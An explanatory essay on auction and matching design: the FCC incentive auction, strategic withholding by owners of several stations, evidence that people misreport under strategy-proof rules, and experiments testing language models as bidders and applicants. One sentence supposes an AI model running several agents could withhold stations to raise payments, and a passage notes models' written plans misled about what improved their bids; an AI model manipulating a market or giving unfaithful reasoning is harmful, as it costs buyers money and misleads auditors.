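The check in step 2 is like colouring a map so that no two neighbouring countries share a colour, with channels in place of colours. Computer scientists call such problems NP-complete, and most believe that any method of solving them will, in the worst cases, take time that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. With 2,993 stations and 29 channels, the number of possible assignments has about 4,300 digits. The auction required about 75,000 checks.

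The FCC first made the problem easier by changing what counted as interference. A station can lose viewers to several neighbours at once, and measuring the total loss for one assignment of channels took days of computer time. The FCC therefore ruled that no single station could interfere with more than 0.5 percent of another's audience, a limit it could check for each pair of stations in advance. In principle, several neighbours could together cause a much larger loss, but in simulations the total was never much above 0.5 percent.

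Leyton-Brown and colleagues then tested two leading commercial software packages and 19 open-source solvers, and found none good enough. But a solver only had to work on the problems this auction would produce, which always involved the same stations and constraints. So they simulated more than a hundred auctions with plausible station values and collected over a million checks from them. An automated search then ran for weeks, trying different combinations of methods on these checks. The result, called SATFC, runs eight solvers side by side.

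SATFC solved more than 96 percent of the checks from new simulations within a minute. The best existing open-source solver solved about 80 percent, and the better commercial package solved less than 40 percent.

When SATFC ran out of time, the FCC treated the answer as no and froze the station's price. If there was in fact room, the FCC paid more than it needed to, but it could still find a channel for every station that stayed on the air. (Doraszelski and colleagues mention that it nevertheless had to pause the auction at times because the software hadn't finished.)

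### The theorem and the owners it covers

Milgrom and Segal proved that in any auction of this type, an owner with one station to sell has an obviously safe strategy, which is to stay in while the price is at least what the station is worth to the owner and leave as soon as it falls below that. The argument is the same as for the ascending clock, with the price falling instead of rising.

The owner only needs to know that the price never rises and that the station can leave the auction whenever the price falls. The theorem therefore holds for these owners even when the software fails to find an answer.

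Side payments remain a problem, as in the simpler auctions, because an owner who will keep broadcasting can sometimes raise another station's price at no cost.

All this applies only to bidders that Milgrom and Segal call "single-minded", who own one station and choose only whether to sell it. Some real owners had several stations, and others might have preferred to move to a lower frequency band. Milgrom and Segal explain that they had judged it most important to attract the hundreds of stations with the lowest values. They expected few of those stations' owners to hire expensive advisers, and most to plan to sell at most one station in any market.

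### Simulating the stations around New York

The FCC can't learn from the theorem whether it will buy the right stations or how much it will pay. Newman, Leyton-Brown and colleagues (2017) studied these questions in a market small enough to compute the best result exactly, in *Assessing Economic Outcomes in Simulated Reverse Clock Auctions for Radio Spectrum*. They started with seven stations in New York City and added every station within two steps of them in the interference network, which gave 202 stations and 70,384 constraints. They drew the stations' values at random from a model that used public data, and set out to clear 21 channels, the FCC's first target.

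Milgrom and Segal summarise the results of five simulations:

| | Vickrey auction | Descending clock |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the stations taken off the air | The lowest possible | 0.8 to 10 percent higher (average 5) |
| Payments to stations | – | 14 to 30 percent lower (average 24) |
| Total processor time | More than 90 days | About 1.5 hours |

In this setting, the mistakes in the choice of stations were small, and the FCC would pay considerably less than in a Vickrey auction. The simulations also helped the designers choose the pricing formula. If the formula had left out volumes, every station would have faced the same price and the FCC would have paid 36 to 54 percent more.

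The quality of the software greatly affected the cost of simulated auctions. *Deep Optimization for Spectrum Repacking* (2017) reports nationwide simulations with 20 sets of values. SATFC solved 99.9 percent of the checks, including trivial ones, and a simpler "greedy" method solved 98.0 percent. The auctions that used the greedy method cost 3.55 times as much, or $5.1 billion more on average. A small gap in solved checks can raise costs this much because a single unanswered check can freeze a station's price while it is still high.

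Newman and colleagues call their work preliminary and say it remains to be shown whether the results hold for other values, participation levels and targets, and for larger sets of stations. They also left out the lower frequency band.

The simulations' most important assumption was that each station had a separate owner who bid truthfully. Milgrom and Segal's theorem justifies assuming truthful bidding only if separate ownership is realistic. Because the simulations assumed both, running more of them couldn't show what would happen where the theorem doesn't apply.

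### Owners with several stations

Suppose one owner has two stations, A and B, worth 10 each, and somebody else owns C, worth 15. Only one of the three can stay on the air, all have the same volume, and the opening price is 30. If everyone bids truthfully, C leaves the auction at 15 and takes the channel, so A and B sell at 15 each. If the owner of A and B instead keeps B out of the auction from the start, B takes the channel and the prices for A and C freeze at 30.

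| | Everyone bids truthfully | The owner withholds B |
|---|---|---|
| A | Sells at 15: gain 5 | Sells at 30: gain 20 |
| B | Sells at 15: gain 5 | Stays on the air: gain 0 |
| C | Stays on the air: gain 0 | Sells at 30: gain 15 |
| The owner's total gain | 10 | 20 |
| The FCC pays | 30 | 60 |

The owner gives up a gain of 5 on B to earn an extra 15 on A. If A and B had separate owners, B's owner would have no reason to withhold it. Anyone who makes decisions for several bidders has the same opportunity, and that could include one AI model running several agents. Withholding is most profitable when the station still for sale has a large volume and the one withheld has a small volume and a high value, so that its owner loses little by not selling it.

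Doraszelski and colleagues found that many owners were in this position. They studied 1,670 stations in 202 local markets, and in 124 of them at least one owner had two or more stations. They estimated each station's value from data on revenues, costs and past sales, then simulated the auction with 100 random draws of these values. An owner with several stations in a market could either bid truthfully on each one or withhold it. For each draw, they looked for every combination of choices in which no owner could gain by changing only its own choices.

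| Simulated auction | Payments with truthful bidding | Payments with withholding | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 126 MHz target, all stations take part | $15.8 billion | $22.5 billion | 42.4% |
| 84 MHz target, all stations take part | $2.48 billion | $2.81 billion | 13.5% |
| 84 MHz target, only actual participants | $4.34 billion | $4.76 billion | 9.8% |

At the 84 MHz target, owners had to withhold only about 29 stations to produce these increases. Owners with one station in a market gained almost as much in percentage terms as the others, without acting strategically.

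In simulations at the 126 MHz target, the private equity firm NRJ gained about $11 million by withholding one of its two Philadelphia stations, which raised the FCC's payments in the city by $539 million. The withheld station was worth only $0.23 million. NRJ gave up a profit of $40.6 million on it but made an extra $51.8 million on the other station.

NRJ was one of three private equity firms that bought 48 stations before the auction. The firms sold 19 to the FCC and another 26 soon afterwards, losing money on the later sales. Doraszelski and colleagues consider this consistent with withholding. It is weak evidence by itself, because the FCC cleared much less spectrum than it had first planned, and the firms may have been left with stations the FCC no longer needed.

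### How much to trust the estimates

At the final target, the simulations predict payments of $2.8 billion, far below the $10.1 billion the FCC actually paid. This is partly because only 898 of the 1,670 stations took part. Simulating only the stations that took part raises the prediction to $4.8 billion, still less than half the actual figure.

Another part of the gap may come from owners with stations in neighbouring markets, whom the researchers mostly had to ignore to keep the computation manageable. When they let NRJ coordinate its Philadelphia bids with those for one station in Harrisburg, payments in Philadelphia rose by 6.3 percent.

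The value estimates can also be far off for individual stations. The researchers valued KCBS, a large Los Angeles station, at about $3.3 billion, but it left the auction at $205 million.

Doraszelski and colleagues argue that their main results probably understate the effect of withholding. Using the actual participants raises the estimated cost of withholding from $334 million to $423 million but lowers the percentage increase. An earlier working paper by the same researchers put the increase at 7.0 to 20.7 percent. The direction of the effect is well supported by both the reasoning and the simulations, but its size in the real auction remains uncertain.

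Researchers can test a model more closely when they have the bids from a finished auction. *Beyond Revenue and Welfare* (2025), a study of Canada's sale of 3800 MHz licences, estimates bidders' values, then simulates the original auction to check those estimates against the observed bidding. After this check, it changes the rules to see what would have happened. A designer can't make this check before the first sale because there are no bids yet.

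In a footnote on withholding, Milgrom and Segal accept that market power was a potential problem and say that it became more important after the design was largely complete, when investors bought several stations in the same markets. They leave its effect as an empirical question, adding that the law kept the bids secret. The FCC has since released the bids. The investors' late purchases explain only a little of the problem, because the three private equity firms held just 4 percent of chain-owned stations. Most of the chains had existed for years, for reasons unrelated to the auction.

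Doraszelski and colleagues propose a rule change that might have helped. An owner who withheld a station would also have to withhold any larger-volume stations it owns, which would often force it to give up the sale it hoped to profit from. In their simulations, the rule removed between 71 and 89 percent of the increase in payments. They set aside whether the FCC could legally have imposed it, and nobody has tried it on real owners.

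### What neither proof nor simulation settled

Some results were guaranteed whatever the stations were worth. Owners with a single station had a safe strategy, and every station that stayed on the air would get a channel. The FCC also couldn't pay stations more than it raised, because the rules required it to lower its target and resume bidding until the wireless companies' payments covered the cost. Milgrom and Segal proved that a clock auction can include such a budget rule and keep its incentive properties. Simulation was the basis for expecting the auction to finish in time, choose roughly the right stations and keep payments low.

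The FCC could not use either method to predict how many owners would take part. It had worried that "sentimental" owners, such as religious groups and colleges, would stay away. But 54 percent of independently owned stations took part, compared with 40 percent of those in chains. The designers would have hoped for this from an auction that small owners could easily understand. However, the FCC ran no other version for comparison, so the simple format may not have been the reason.

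The demand from wireless companies was also unknown, and it did much to determine how much spectrum changed hands.

| Target | Stations asked for | Wireless companies offered |
|---|---|---|
| 126 MHz | $86.4 billion | $23.1 billion |
| 114 MHz | $54.6 billion | $21.5 billion |
| 108 MHz | $40.3 billion | $19.7 billion |
| 84 MHz | $10.1 billion | $19.6 billion |

Doraszelski and colleagues doubt that withholding prevented the FCC from clearing 108 MHz. Even if withholding had raised the stations' demands at that stage by 42 percent, as in the simulations for the highest target, the stations would still have demanded about $28 billion without it, well above what the wireless companies offered. The next target was 84 MHz, so the auction did not show whether the FCC could have cleared an amount in between.

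## Checking whether people play the strategy the theorem recommends

The simulations of the incentive auction assumed truthful bids. Milgrom and Segal's theorem is a good reason to expect such bids from an owner with one station, but it doesn't establish that owners made them. In any strategy-proof market, a theorist can prove from the rules that truthful reporting is best, but whether participants actually report truthfully has to be checked by studying their behavior.

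It is hard to check whether applicants report their preferences honestly, because the organiser doesn't know what they really want. A list that puts Boston above Seattle looks the same whether or not it is honest. In a laboratory, experimenters attach money to each outcome, so they know what a subject ought to prefer. Outside it, researchers have had to find other methods. Rees-Jones and Shorrer (2023), in *Behavioral Economics in Education Market Design*, review both kinds of work and conclude that some people misreport under strategy-proof rules in both settings. In the laboratory, they continue to do so despite advice, training and experience.

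### Asking medical students

One way to check is to ask participants. In 2012, Rees-Jones surveyed students at 23 American medical schools after they had submitted their lists for the residency match but before they knew the results (*Suboptimal Behavior in Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, 2016). Of the 561 whose lists had at least two programs, 17 percent said they hadn't reported the exact order of their true preferences.

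That figure probably overstates the problem. Only 5 percent said they had chosen their list strategically, and two people thought they had made a mistake. The other 11 percent gave other reasons, often family or location. Rees-Jones suspects that some of them took "preferences" to mean only professional preferences, but a student who ranks Cleveland first because her husband works there is still reporting her true preferences. Rees-Jones therefore relies mainly on the 5 percent. Private deals explain little of the misreporting. Sixteen respondents said a program had offered to rank them higher in return for a high ranking, and only three of them submitted an untruthful list.

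In *An experimental investigation of preference misrepresentation in the residency match*, Rees-Jones and Skowronek (2018) observed students' choices directly instead of relying on their own accounts. Just after the 2017 deadline for lists, they ran a small match, with money at stake, for 1,714 students from 25 medical schools. Each student competed with 49 simulated applicants for places at five imaginary programs, which had ten places each. Matching to the best program paid a $50 gift card, the others paid $25, $15, $10 and $7.50, and a student who didn't match got $5. They told students that the algorithm was the same as in the real match. Every student had some chance at every program, so any list that departed from the order of the payments lowered a student's expected earnings.

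Even so, 399 of them, or 23.3 percent, submitted such a list, only days after using the same kind of procedure for their own careers. About two-thirds of these students ranked all five programs but in the wrong order, and most of the others left programs out.

Distrust of the organisers can't explain much of this, because 97.3 percent trusted them to run the algorithm honestly. People may also rank a likely result highly to spare themselves disappointment. Rees-Jones and Skowronek asked a random half of the students to state, before submitting a list, where they expected to match, and it made no difference.

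The 23.3 percent isn't an estimate of how many students misreport in the real match. The survey took about ten minutes, and students presumably think harder when deciding where to live for several years. Those who admitted misreporting in the real match erred more often in the exercise than the rest did (33.0 percent against 22.6 percent), but two-thirds of them still got it right.

### Ranking a place without a scholarship first

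The best field evidence comes from an admissions system whose design happened to make this check possible. In 2014, Israeli universities and colleges began to admit graduate students in psychology through a version of applicant-proposing deferred acceptance. Some programs offered the same place with or without a scholarship, and applicants ranked the two separately, so an applicant could rank program A with funding first, program B second, and program A without funding third.

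It also let applicants rank funded and unfunded places in the same program separately, and almost everyone should rank the funded place higher. The scholarships for master's students ranged from about $2,000 to $23,000 a year, were prestigious and came with no conditions. Programs would not see applicants' lists. Hassidim, Romm and Shorrer, in *“Strategic” Behavior in a Strategy-Proof Environment*, examined the 704 lists from 2014 and 2015 that included an unfunded place in a program that also offered funded ones. In 137 of them, or 19.5 percent, the applicant had ranked the unfunded place above the funded one or left the funded one out.

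Misclicks seem unlikely to explain the error. A warning appeared whenever someone ranked only some of a program's options, and fewer than 4 percent of those who made the error mentioned any technical problem in a later survey. Every email from the matching system also told applicants to submit their true preferences and that a false list could only hurt them.

Two of the three researchers had proposed the new system, so they had no obvious interest in finding that people misunderstood it. Roth discussed the finding in a 2020 blog post titled *incentive compatibility is not enough*. He thought it was the first time anyone had found applicants systematically misreporting, "perhaps out of confusion", in a labour market clearinghouse of this kind.

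The Israeli data also provide a check on surveys. Of the 53 people who had made the error and answered the 2015 survey, only 29 admitted it. If American medical students are similar, more of them may have submitted strategic lists than the 5 percent who admitted doing so.

| Evidence | What counts as a misreport | Share |
|---|---|---|
| US residency match, 2012 (561 students) | Student says she chose her list strategically | 5% |
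| The same students | Student says for any reason that her list wasn't her true order | 17% |
| US residency applicants, 2017 (1,714 students) | List in a paid exercise doesn't follow the payments | 23.3% |
| Israeli psychology match, 2014–15 (704 lists) | Unfunded place ranked above, or without, the funded one | 19.5% |

These rates measure different things, and none is the share of all applicants who misreport in a real match. The Israeli figure would be about 7 percent as a share of all lists submitted. But it includes only one kind of error, and would miss an applicant who ranked her second-favourite program first to improve her chances.

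### How much the mistakes cost

A false list hurts an applicant only if it loses her a place she would otherwise have got. Ben, for instance, could have ranked Mercy first without getting a worse place. Georgy Artemov, Yeon-Koo Che and Yinghua He found that many applicants to Australian universities submitted lists that could hurt but not help them, though most of these errors made no difference to where they ended up.

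In some of the other evidence, too, people with weak prospects make more mistakes and have less to lose by them. In Israel, applicants whom no program would take on any terms were twice as likely to make the funding error. In the American exercise, Rees-Jones and Skowronek assigned each student a test score at random, and a higher score improved the student's chances. The error rate was 28.6 percent in the second-lowest tenth of scores and 14.0 percent in the second-highest.

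Students who misreported in the exercise still earned less on average, $18.20 compared with $22.80 for the others. Part of the gap exists because students with low scores both earned less and misreported more often, but misreporters also did worse than others with similar scores. Hassidim and colleagues found that some Israeli applicants lost scholarships by misreporting. They also reanalysed a laboratory experiment by Li, in which misreporting was associated with an average loss of about a third of average earnings.

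An applicant's judgement of her own chances can be wrong, too. In Mexico City, researchers told some students how they could expect to score on the exam that determined their priority for high schools. Underconfident students then listed more academic schools and were more likely to get into one. Hassidim and colleagues think pessimistic students had been leaving out schools they wanted. If so, the omissions seemed harmless to the students only because they had misjudged their chances.

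I think the finding that errors do little harm is a good reason not to panic about error rates of 20 percent, but it doesn't justify ignoring them. A designer who wants to know how much harm errors do in a particular market has to measure that separately from how common they are.

### Sealed bids and rising clocks

People err in auctions even when they know what the item is worth to them. In 1993, John Kagel and Dan Levin reported on second-price auctions in which experimenters assigned each bidder a value for the item. The subjects tended to bid more than that value, according to *Engineering Simplicity* (Zhu, Shah and Parkes, 2026), which uses the human results as a comparison for tests on language models.

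Overbidding can persist because it costs a bidder money only when the highest rival bid falls between the bidder's value and their bid. A bidder can overbid for many rounds without losing money, and the higher bid seems to improve the chance of winning.

Li's theory of obvious strategy-proofness predicts that people will do better in a rising-clock auction than in a sealed-bid one. He tested it in the laboratory with pairs of formats that give the same result if everyone plays their best strategy. One pair consisted of these two auctions. Another consisted of two versions of serial dictatorship, in which participants choose prizes in order of priority. In one version they took turns picking from the remaining prizes, and in the other they submitted ranked lists in advance and a computer picked for them.

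Subjects played the safe strategy significantly more often in the obviously strategy-proof formats. The serial dictatorship result is striking because the task was so simple. Each prize was worth the same amount to every subject, and subjects only had to rank the prizes from most to least money. According to Hassidim and colleagues, nearly 30 percent of the lists were wrong. The same person was about three times as likely to misreport after the strongest signal of low priority as after the strongest signal of high priority.

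Li's experiment, however, changed several features of the auction at once by replacing sealed bids with a clock. In 2022, Yves Breitmoser and Sebastian Schweighofer-Kodritsch repeated the auction part and added three intermediate formats. In one, bidders submitted sealed bids and then watched a clock rise through them, which alone improved bidding significantly. Letting people bid on the clock as it rose makes the auction obviously strategy-proof, but it added no significant further improvement. Telling bidders when their rivals had dropped out did help, although this information is irrelevant in theory.

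So clocks improve bidding, but perhaps not for the reason the theory gives. An organiser who has to use sealed bids might get some of the benefit just by explaining the auction to bidders as a clock auction.

### Why a stable match can't borrow the clock's trick

A residency match might be able to use a simple sequence of questions in place of a list. With the same three students, it could start by asking Ana, who is City's first choice, whether City is her favourite hospital. If she says yes, she can have the job at once, and if she says no, City remains available to her, so it is obvious that she can safely answer honestly.

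If Ben is asked the same question before anyone else has answered, he may name City, his favourite, and still end up at Mercy, his last choice. If he names Lakeside instead, he might get it. The worst result of telling the truth is worse than the best result of lying, so the question fails Li's test. Ben has to reason that whenever the lie would get him Lakeside, the truth would get him Lakeside or City.

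The organiser would like to ask only questions whose honest answer is obviously safe. In *Stable Matching Mechanisms are Not Obviously Strategy-Proof*, Ashlagi and Gonczarowski (2015) proved that every procedure that guarantees a stable matching will at some point ask a student a question that fails this standard, unless the schools' or hospitals' rankings are sufficiently similar. Serial dictatorship meets the standard when people take turns choosing, but it ignores what the hospitals want.

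### Showing people why the truth is safe

If the procedure can't change, its description can. Organisers usually explain deferred acceptance as a series of applications and rejections. This is accurate, but Roth needed a paper to prove from it that students can't gain by lying. Gonczarowski, Heffetz and Thomas (2022), in *Strategyproofness-Exposing Descriptions of Matching Mechanisms*, found a different way to describe the same result to one applicant at a time:

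1. Leave the applicant out and run deferred acceptance with the hospitals making the offers.
2. Her menu is every hospital that prefers her to the person it has just been matched with, or that has an empty place and would accept her.
3. She gets whichever hospital on the menu she ranked highest.

Without Ana, City gets Ben, Lakeside gets Carla and Mercy stays empty. City prefers Ana to Ben, but Lakeside prefers Carla to Ana, so Ana's menu is City and Mercy, and she gets City. A cleverer list could not have got her Lakeside, because Lakeside isn't on the menu and her list can't change that. Her list only determines which hospital on the menu she gets, and an honest list gets her the one she likes best.

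The description works out each applicant's job separately, so it no longer explains why two people don't end up with the same one. For a different rule, in which applicants trade their priorities, a small change to the usual explanation shows both why this can't happen and why applicants do best by ranking jobs truthfully. Gonczarowski and colleagues prove that no comparably small change works for deferred acceptance.

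In *Describing Deferred Acceptance and Strategyproofness to Participants*, Gonczarowski, Heffetz and colleagues (2024) tested whether descriptions of the mechanism help people. The participants were 287 Cornell students and 255 people recruited online. Each received one of five descriptions with training, played ten paid rounds of deferred acceptance against computerised opponents, and took a test on whether a false ranking could ever help. None of the descriptions told people how to rank the prizes.

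| What the description explained | Score on the test | Truthful rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Almost nothing | 54% | 48% |
| Applications and rejections | 56% | 56% |
| The menu, and how to work it out | 58% | 50% |
| A textbook definition of strategy-proofness in everyday words | 62% | 53% |
| Only that your list can't affect your menu and you get your favourite from it | 71% | 59% |

Three-quarters of the people who learned about applications and rejections could work out a result without a mistake at the first attempt. Yet they scored hardly better on the test than people who had learned almost nothing. Knowing how a procedure works is quite different from knowing that it is safe to be honest in it, and a clearinghouse that publishes only its algorithm teaches participants the less useful of the two.

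People given the short menu description did best on the test, well ahead of those given the full version with its calculations. The short description had a much smaller effect on behaviour than on test scores, and even in that group, four rankings in ten were untruthful.

Most people who scored above roughly 75 to 80 percent on the test ranked truthfully in at least eight rounds out of ten. Below that, truthful play stayed at around half, with little difference between lower and higher scores. It looks as if people have to grasp the point fully before it changes how they rank. But this is a correlation, and those who grasped it may also have been more careful in other ways, so teaching everyone else to the same score might not make them behave the same.

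Plain advice is the other option, and the evidence on it is mixed. In the American exercise, students who had received advice from the match's own website were 12 percentage points more likely to submit the right list, or 10 points after Rees-Jones and Skowronek adjusted for students' other characteristics. Advice from fellow students had no such association after the same adjustment, and much of what students had heard from all sources was wrong. But students chose whether to seek advice, so those who read official websites may differ from those who don't. The Israeli applicants had plenty of official advice, and a fifth of the relevant lists still contained the error.

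### Honest reports without a guarantee

People can misreport their preferences even when honesty is safe, and they can also report honestly under a rule that doesn't make it safe. Some economists have proposed a modified rule for schools called efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance. If the three hospitals were schools, the swap that Ana and Carla wanted would be unstable only because City gives Ben priority over Carla. Ben gains nothing from this priority, and under the modified rule he can agree to waive it so that the swap goes ahead.

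In a laboratory experiment, Claudia Cerrone, Yoan Hermstrüwer and Onur Kesten found that participants reported truthfully more often under this rule than under ordinary deferred acceptance, even though this rule isn't strategy-proof. Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026), in *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, also describe high rates of truthful reporting under it in recent experiments with people.

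An incentive theorem is thus neither sufficient nor necessary for people to be honest. I still think its guarantee matters. A consultant who advises families every year may spot chances to gain by lying that laboratory subjects miss in an afternoon, as the longer simulations of the London Hospital scheme suggested. The guarantee also matters for a reason unrelated to how many people are truthful, which Boston's schools illustrate best.

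### What Boston gained

Boston used to assign pupils to public schools by a rule now known as immediate acceptance. Each school first considered only the pupils who had ranked it first, and admitted them until it was full. These admissions were final. Rejected pupils then competed for any places left at their second choices.

Suppose Rosa has high priority at Elm, her local school, but prefers Park. If she ranks Park first and doesn't get in, she may find Elm already full of pupils with lower priority who ranked it first. (Deferred acceptance would let her displace one of them.) Her parents may do better to rank Elm first and give up on Park. To decide, they need to know how many others will apply to each school and what her chances are.

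Some Boston families, but not all, clearly considered where places would be available. Rees-Jones and Shorrer describe research finding that many pupils left without a place could have had one with a more strategic list. Those who lost out had often followed the form's apparent instructions. If strategic skill is more common among privileged families, a rule like this adds to their advantages.

In 2005, Boston decided to switch to deferred acceptance. Under the old rule, telling parents to list schools in their true order would have been bad advice for some of them, and good advice would have depended on what other families did. Under deferred acceptance, listing schools in their true order is the right advice for every family that can list all the schools it wants, whatever other families do. Parents don't have to understand why, as long as they believe it. Rees-Jones and Shorrer, who have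 documented many of the mistakes people make, consider being able to give such simple and trustworthy advice a major advantage, even though some people don't follow it. Nobody could give the same assurance under the efficiency-adjusted rule, even if its users report honestly in practice.

The change also shifts who is at risk from strategic errors. Immediate acceptance can hurt parents who don't strategize, whereas under deferred acceptance a family can safely list its true preferences and risks hurting itself only if it tries to game the system.

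That doesn't quite level the playing field, because confusion isn't spread evenly either. In the 2017 exercise, women were 8 percentage points more likely than men to submit a wrong list, and students without credible advice also did worse. The pattern for women may not be general, since in the 2012 survey more men than women said they had ranked strategically (7 percent against 4). A district that adopts a strategy-proof rule still has to reach the parents who would otherwise hear about it from their neighbours. In a passage quoted by Gonczarowski and colleagues, Thayer Morrill and Roth say their work with school districts taught them to help design the explanation as well as the mechanism.

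## Testing markets with AI participants

Gonczarowski and colleagues had to recruit, train and pay 542 people to compare five explanations of deferred acceptance. A researcher can test how language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, respond to five explanations by changing a few lines of text and rerunning the experiment. Companies have begun to offer language models as agents that shop and negotiate for customers. If people used such agents in an auction or a matching market, the designer would need to know what bids or preferences the agents would submit.

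These experiments can be very large. Hoshino and colleagues tested 210 combinations of market rules, preferences, wording and model, and ran each one 100 times, for a total of 21,000 small markets. Kagel and Roth ran 25 markets in a laboratory session. The experimenter also chooses every word of the prompt, so two runs can differ by only one sentence.

But experimenters have less control over incentives with AI models than with human subjects in the laboratory. A human subject keeps the money she earns, whereas an experimenter can only tell a model that an item is worth $34 to it and that it should try to earn as much as possible. If the model bids badly, it may have misjudged the incentives or stopped pursuing the goal.

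### How much a thousand runs are worth

A model that makes no mistakes in 30 runs could still have a true error rate of almost 10 percent, because a model that errs one time in ten will complete 30 independent runs without a mistake about 4 percent of the time. Six hundred runs without a mistake would lower that upper limit to half a percent. Researchers can easily run a language model 600 times, but the runs may not be independent, which this calculation assumes.

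Zhu and colleagues asked their models to write a short plan before each bid. Roughly 40 percent of the plans for sealed bids were exact copies of another plan that the same model had written with the same instructions and the same value for the item, and they led to the same bid. Removing the duplicates left 8,839 of 14,073 plans and didn't change the main results, but the original number greatly overstated how much evidence there was.

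### Sealed bids, clocks and school rankings

Zhu and colleagues used four older models in their experiment, which they published at the end of September 2026. They wanted models that could follow the rules but still made enough mistakes to study.

Each auction had three bidders, all copies of one model. Every bidder received a random value between $0 and $49, with each whole number equally likely. The sealed-bid version was a second-price auction. In the clock version, the price rose by 50 cents at a time, and bidders didn't learn when the others left.

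The matching experiment had four students and four schools with one place each. Copies of a model played the students and ranked the schools under deferred acceptance. The instructions gave each student's true preferences and also mentioned which schools most applicants seemed to favour, information that should not change an honest list. The error rate is the share of pairs of schools that a list puts in the wrong order. A list of four schools has six pairs, so swapping two adjacent schools gives an error rate of one in six.

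| Model | Average sealed bid | Average clock exit | Ranking errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku (Anthropic) | $0.50 below value | $0.10 below value | 5.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (Google) | $1.60 below | $1.20 below | 7.6% |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | $3.30 below | $0.50 below | 1.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B (Google) | $5.30 below | $0.30 below | 2.6% |

People tend to bid too much in second-price auctions, but all four models bid too little on average. Some bids were $10 to $20 away from the bidder's value. The clock auction brought every model's average closer to truthful bidding, although Gemini improved only slightly.

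Overbids and underbids can cancel out in these averages. Claude's sealed bids were only 50 cents too low on average, but they missed by about $2 on average when the direction of the error is ignored. GPT-4o made the fewest mistakes ranking schools but was second worst in the sealed-bid auction, so a model's record in one strategy-proof market is a poor guide to its behaviour in another.

Experiments with people had suggested that describing a sealed-bid auction as a clock auction might help bidders. Among the models, such descriptions greatly improved Gemma's performance and worsened Gemini's, but had no clear effect overall.

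Deferred acceptance has an obviously strategy-proof version when the schools' priorities are similar enough, and Zhu and colleagues chose priorities that met this condition. In that version, software asks one student at a time whether a particular school is her favourite among those remaining, and if she says yes, she gets the place immediately.

All four models had a recorded ranking error of zero in this version. But a student who answers "yes" to the first question has chosen only one school, so she has no pair to put in the wrong order. Zhu and colleagues therefore checked the individual answers. Claude made 16 mistakes in 194 decisions, Gemma made 3 in 210, and the other two models made none. In most of its mistakes, Claude refused its favourite school. These rates count decisions rather than pairs of schools, so they don't show whether the questions reduced errors.

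### Telling a model that rejection is safe

A short addition to the instructions improved the rankings most. It began "Rejections only redirect, never eliminate", and explained that a student's list determines the order in which schools consider her, not whether they do. With this text, the average error fell from 4.2 percent to 0.2 percent.

The addition addresses the fear that makes people leave out popular schools, which is justified under Boston's old rule but not under deferred acceptance.

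Other additions, which asked the models to think harder, often made things worse.

| Text added to the instructions | Average ranking error |
|---|---|
| None | 4.2% |
| Rejection is safe | 0.2% |
| The possible outcomes, laid out as a tree | 1.7% |
| Think one rejection ahead | 7.8% |
| Think two rejections ahead | 5.1% |
| Consider what the other students will do | 5.1% |
| Consider what they expect you to do | 9.1% |
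| Behave like someone who dislikes risk | 18.8% |

Prompts to think about other students increased Gemma's error rate the most. It rose from 2.6 percent to 14.3 percent when the instructions asked what the others expected of it. Zhu and colleagues suspect that such prompts give a model more to strategize about without showing that it doesn't need to strategize. The results fit that explanation but don't establish it, because the experiment measured only what the models wrote and chose.

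The last row of the table is the most worrying for a real market. An honest list is the safest choice for someone who dislikes risk, so the instruction should have changed nothing. The organiser of a market writes only some of what an agent reads, and the agent's owner may well tell it to be careful, which could undo a good explanation from the organiser. Zhu and colleagues added the safety message and the instruction separately, so they didn't test whether the message would still work when an agent reads both.

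### Better bids without better explanations

Many of the low bids came from the most common written plan, which was to bid a little below the item's value to keep a profit margin. This makes sense in a first-price auction, where the winner pays her own bid, but not in a second-price one.

GPT-4o planned to bid below value about equally often under each payment rule, in 66 percent of first-price auctions, 68 percent of second-price auctions and 60 percent of auctions in which the winner paid the third-highest bid. It had apparently learned to do this from ordinary buying and selling, and did it even where the rules made it a mistake.

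The models generally bid as they had planned. When a plan named a price, the bid was almost always close to it. When a plan called for bidding above or below the value, three of the four models did so at least 97 percent of the time, and Gemma did so 83 percent of the time.

But when Zhu and colleagues changed the instructions, better bidding didn't come with better explanations. The table shows how three additions affected the plans and the average distance between bid and value.

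| Text added to the instructions | Plans with the relevant reasoning | Average miss |
|---|---|---|
| Your bid determines whether you win, not what you pay | 0% before and after | $3.20 → $1.95 |
| The two possible outcomes, winning and losing, laid out | 33.0% → 32.7% | $3.20 → $1.29 |
| Consider the worst case for each bid | 2% → 43% | $3.24 → $3.07 |

Bids were much better after the first addition, but none of the 600 plans written after it repeated its point about winning and paying. The third addition filled the plans with talk of worst cases but had no detectable effect on the bids overall. An auditor who read only the plans would have wrongly concluded that the third addition improved the bids more than the first.

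The two improvements in bidding are statistically significant as main comparisons, but they just miss the usual 5 percent threshold after correcting for all twenty additions that the researchers tried. The measure of reasoning is also rough, because it relies mainly on searching the plans for particular words. As a check, a separate language model read a sample of the plans using a broader definition and found that only 2.7 percent of them contained an explanation of why truthful bidding is safe. None of this shows what happened inside the models, which may have used an idea without writing it down.

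### More capable models

In an appendix, Zhu and colleagues report running the same sealed-bid auction with GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. These models' bids differed from their values by an average of only 3 cents, which left no room for improvement from the additions that had helped the older models. Many of the newer models' plans contained a formal argument that truthful bidding is a dominant strategy, an argument that was almost absent from the older models' plans.

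Then a different description of the same auction produced a large error. Under this description, each bidder's "price to win" was the highest bid from anyone else, and a bidder who offered more would win and pay that price. The description is accurate and follows the menu approach, from which people had learned the most about deferred acceptance.

Claude Sonnet 5 went from exactly truthful bids to missing by $8.70 on average. Many of its plans correctly derived the best strategy for a first-price auction, which with three bidders and evenly spread values is to bid two-thirds of your value. A bidder with a value of $30 would offer $20. If all bidders did this, the average miss would be about $8.20, so this mistake accounts for most of the increase. Gemini 2.5 Flash's average miss also grew, from 12 cents to $2.24. The two GPT-5 models weren't affected.

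So good results with one wording don't guarantee good results with another, even for models that can prove the relevant theorem. The experiment doesn't show whether stronger models would make this mistake less often. The GPT-5 results suggest they could avoid it, but the Claude result is a reason to test them first.

### Five matching rules

Hoshino and colleagues used newer models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, from the start. Each market had five applicants and five employers, schools or nurseries with one place each. Everyone knew everyone else's preferences, which gave a strategic applicant the best possible chance of finding a lie that would help it. They registered their hypotheses before collecting data.

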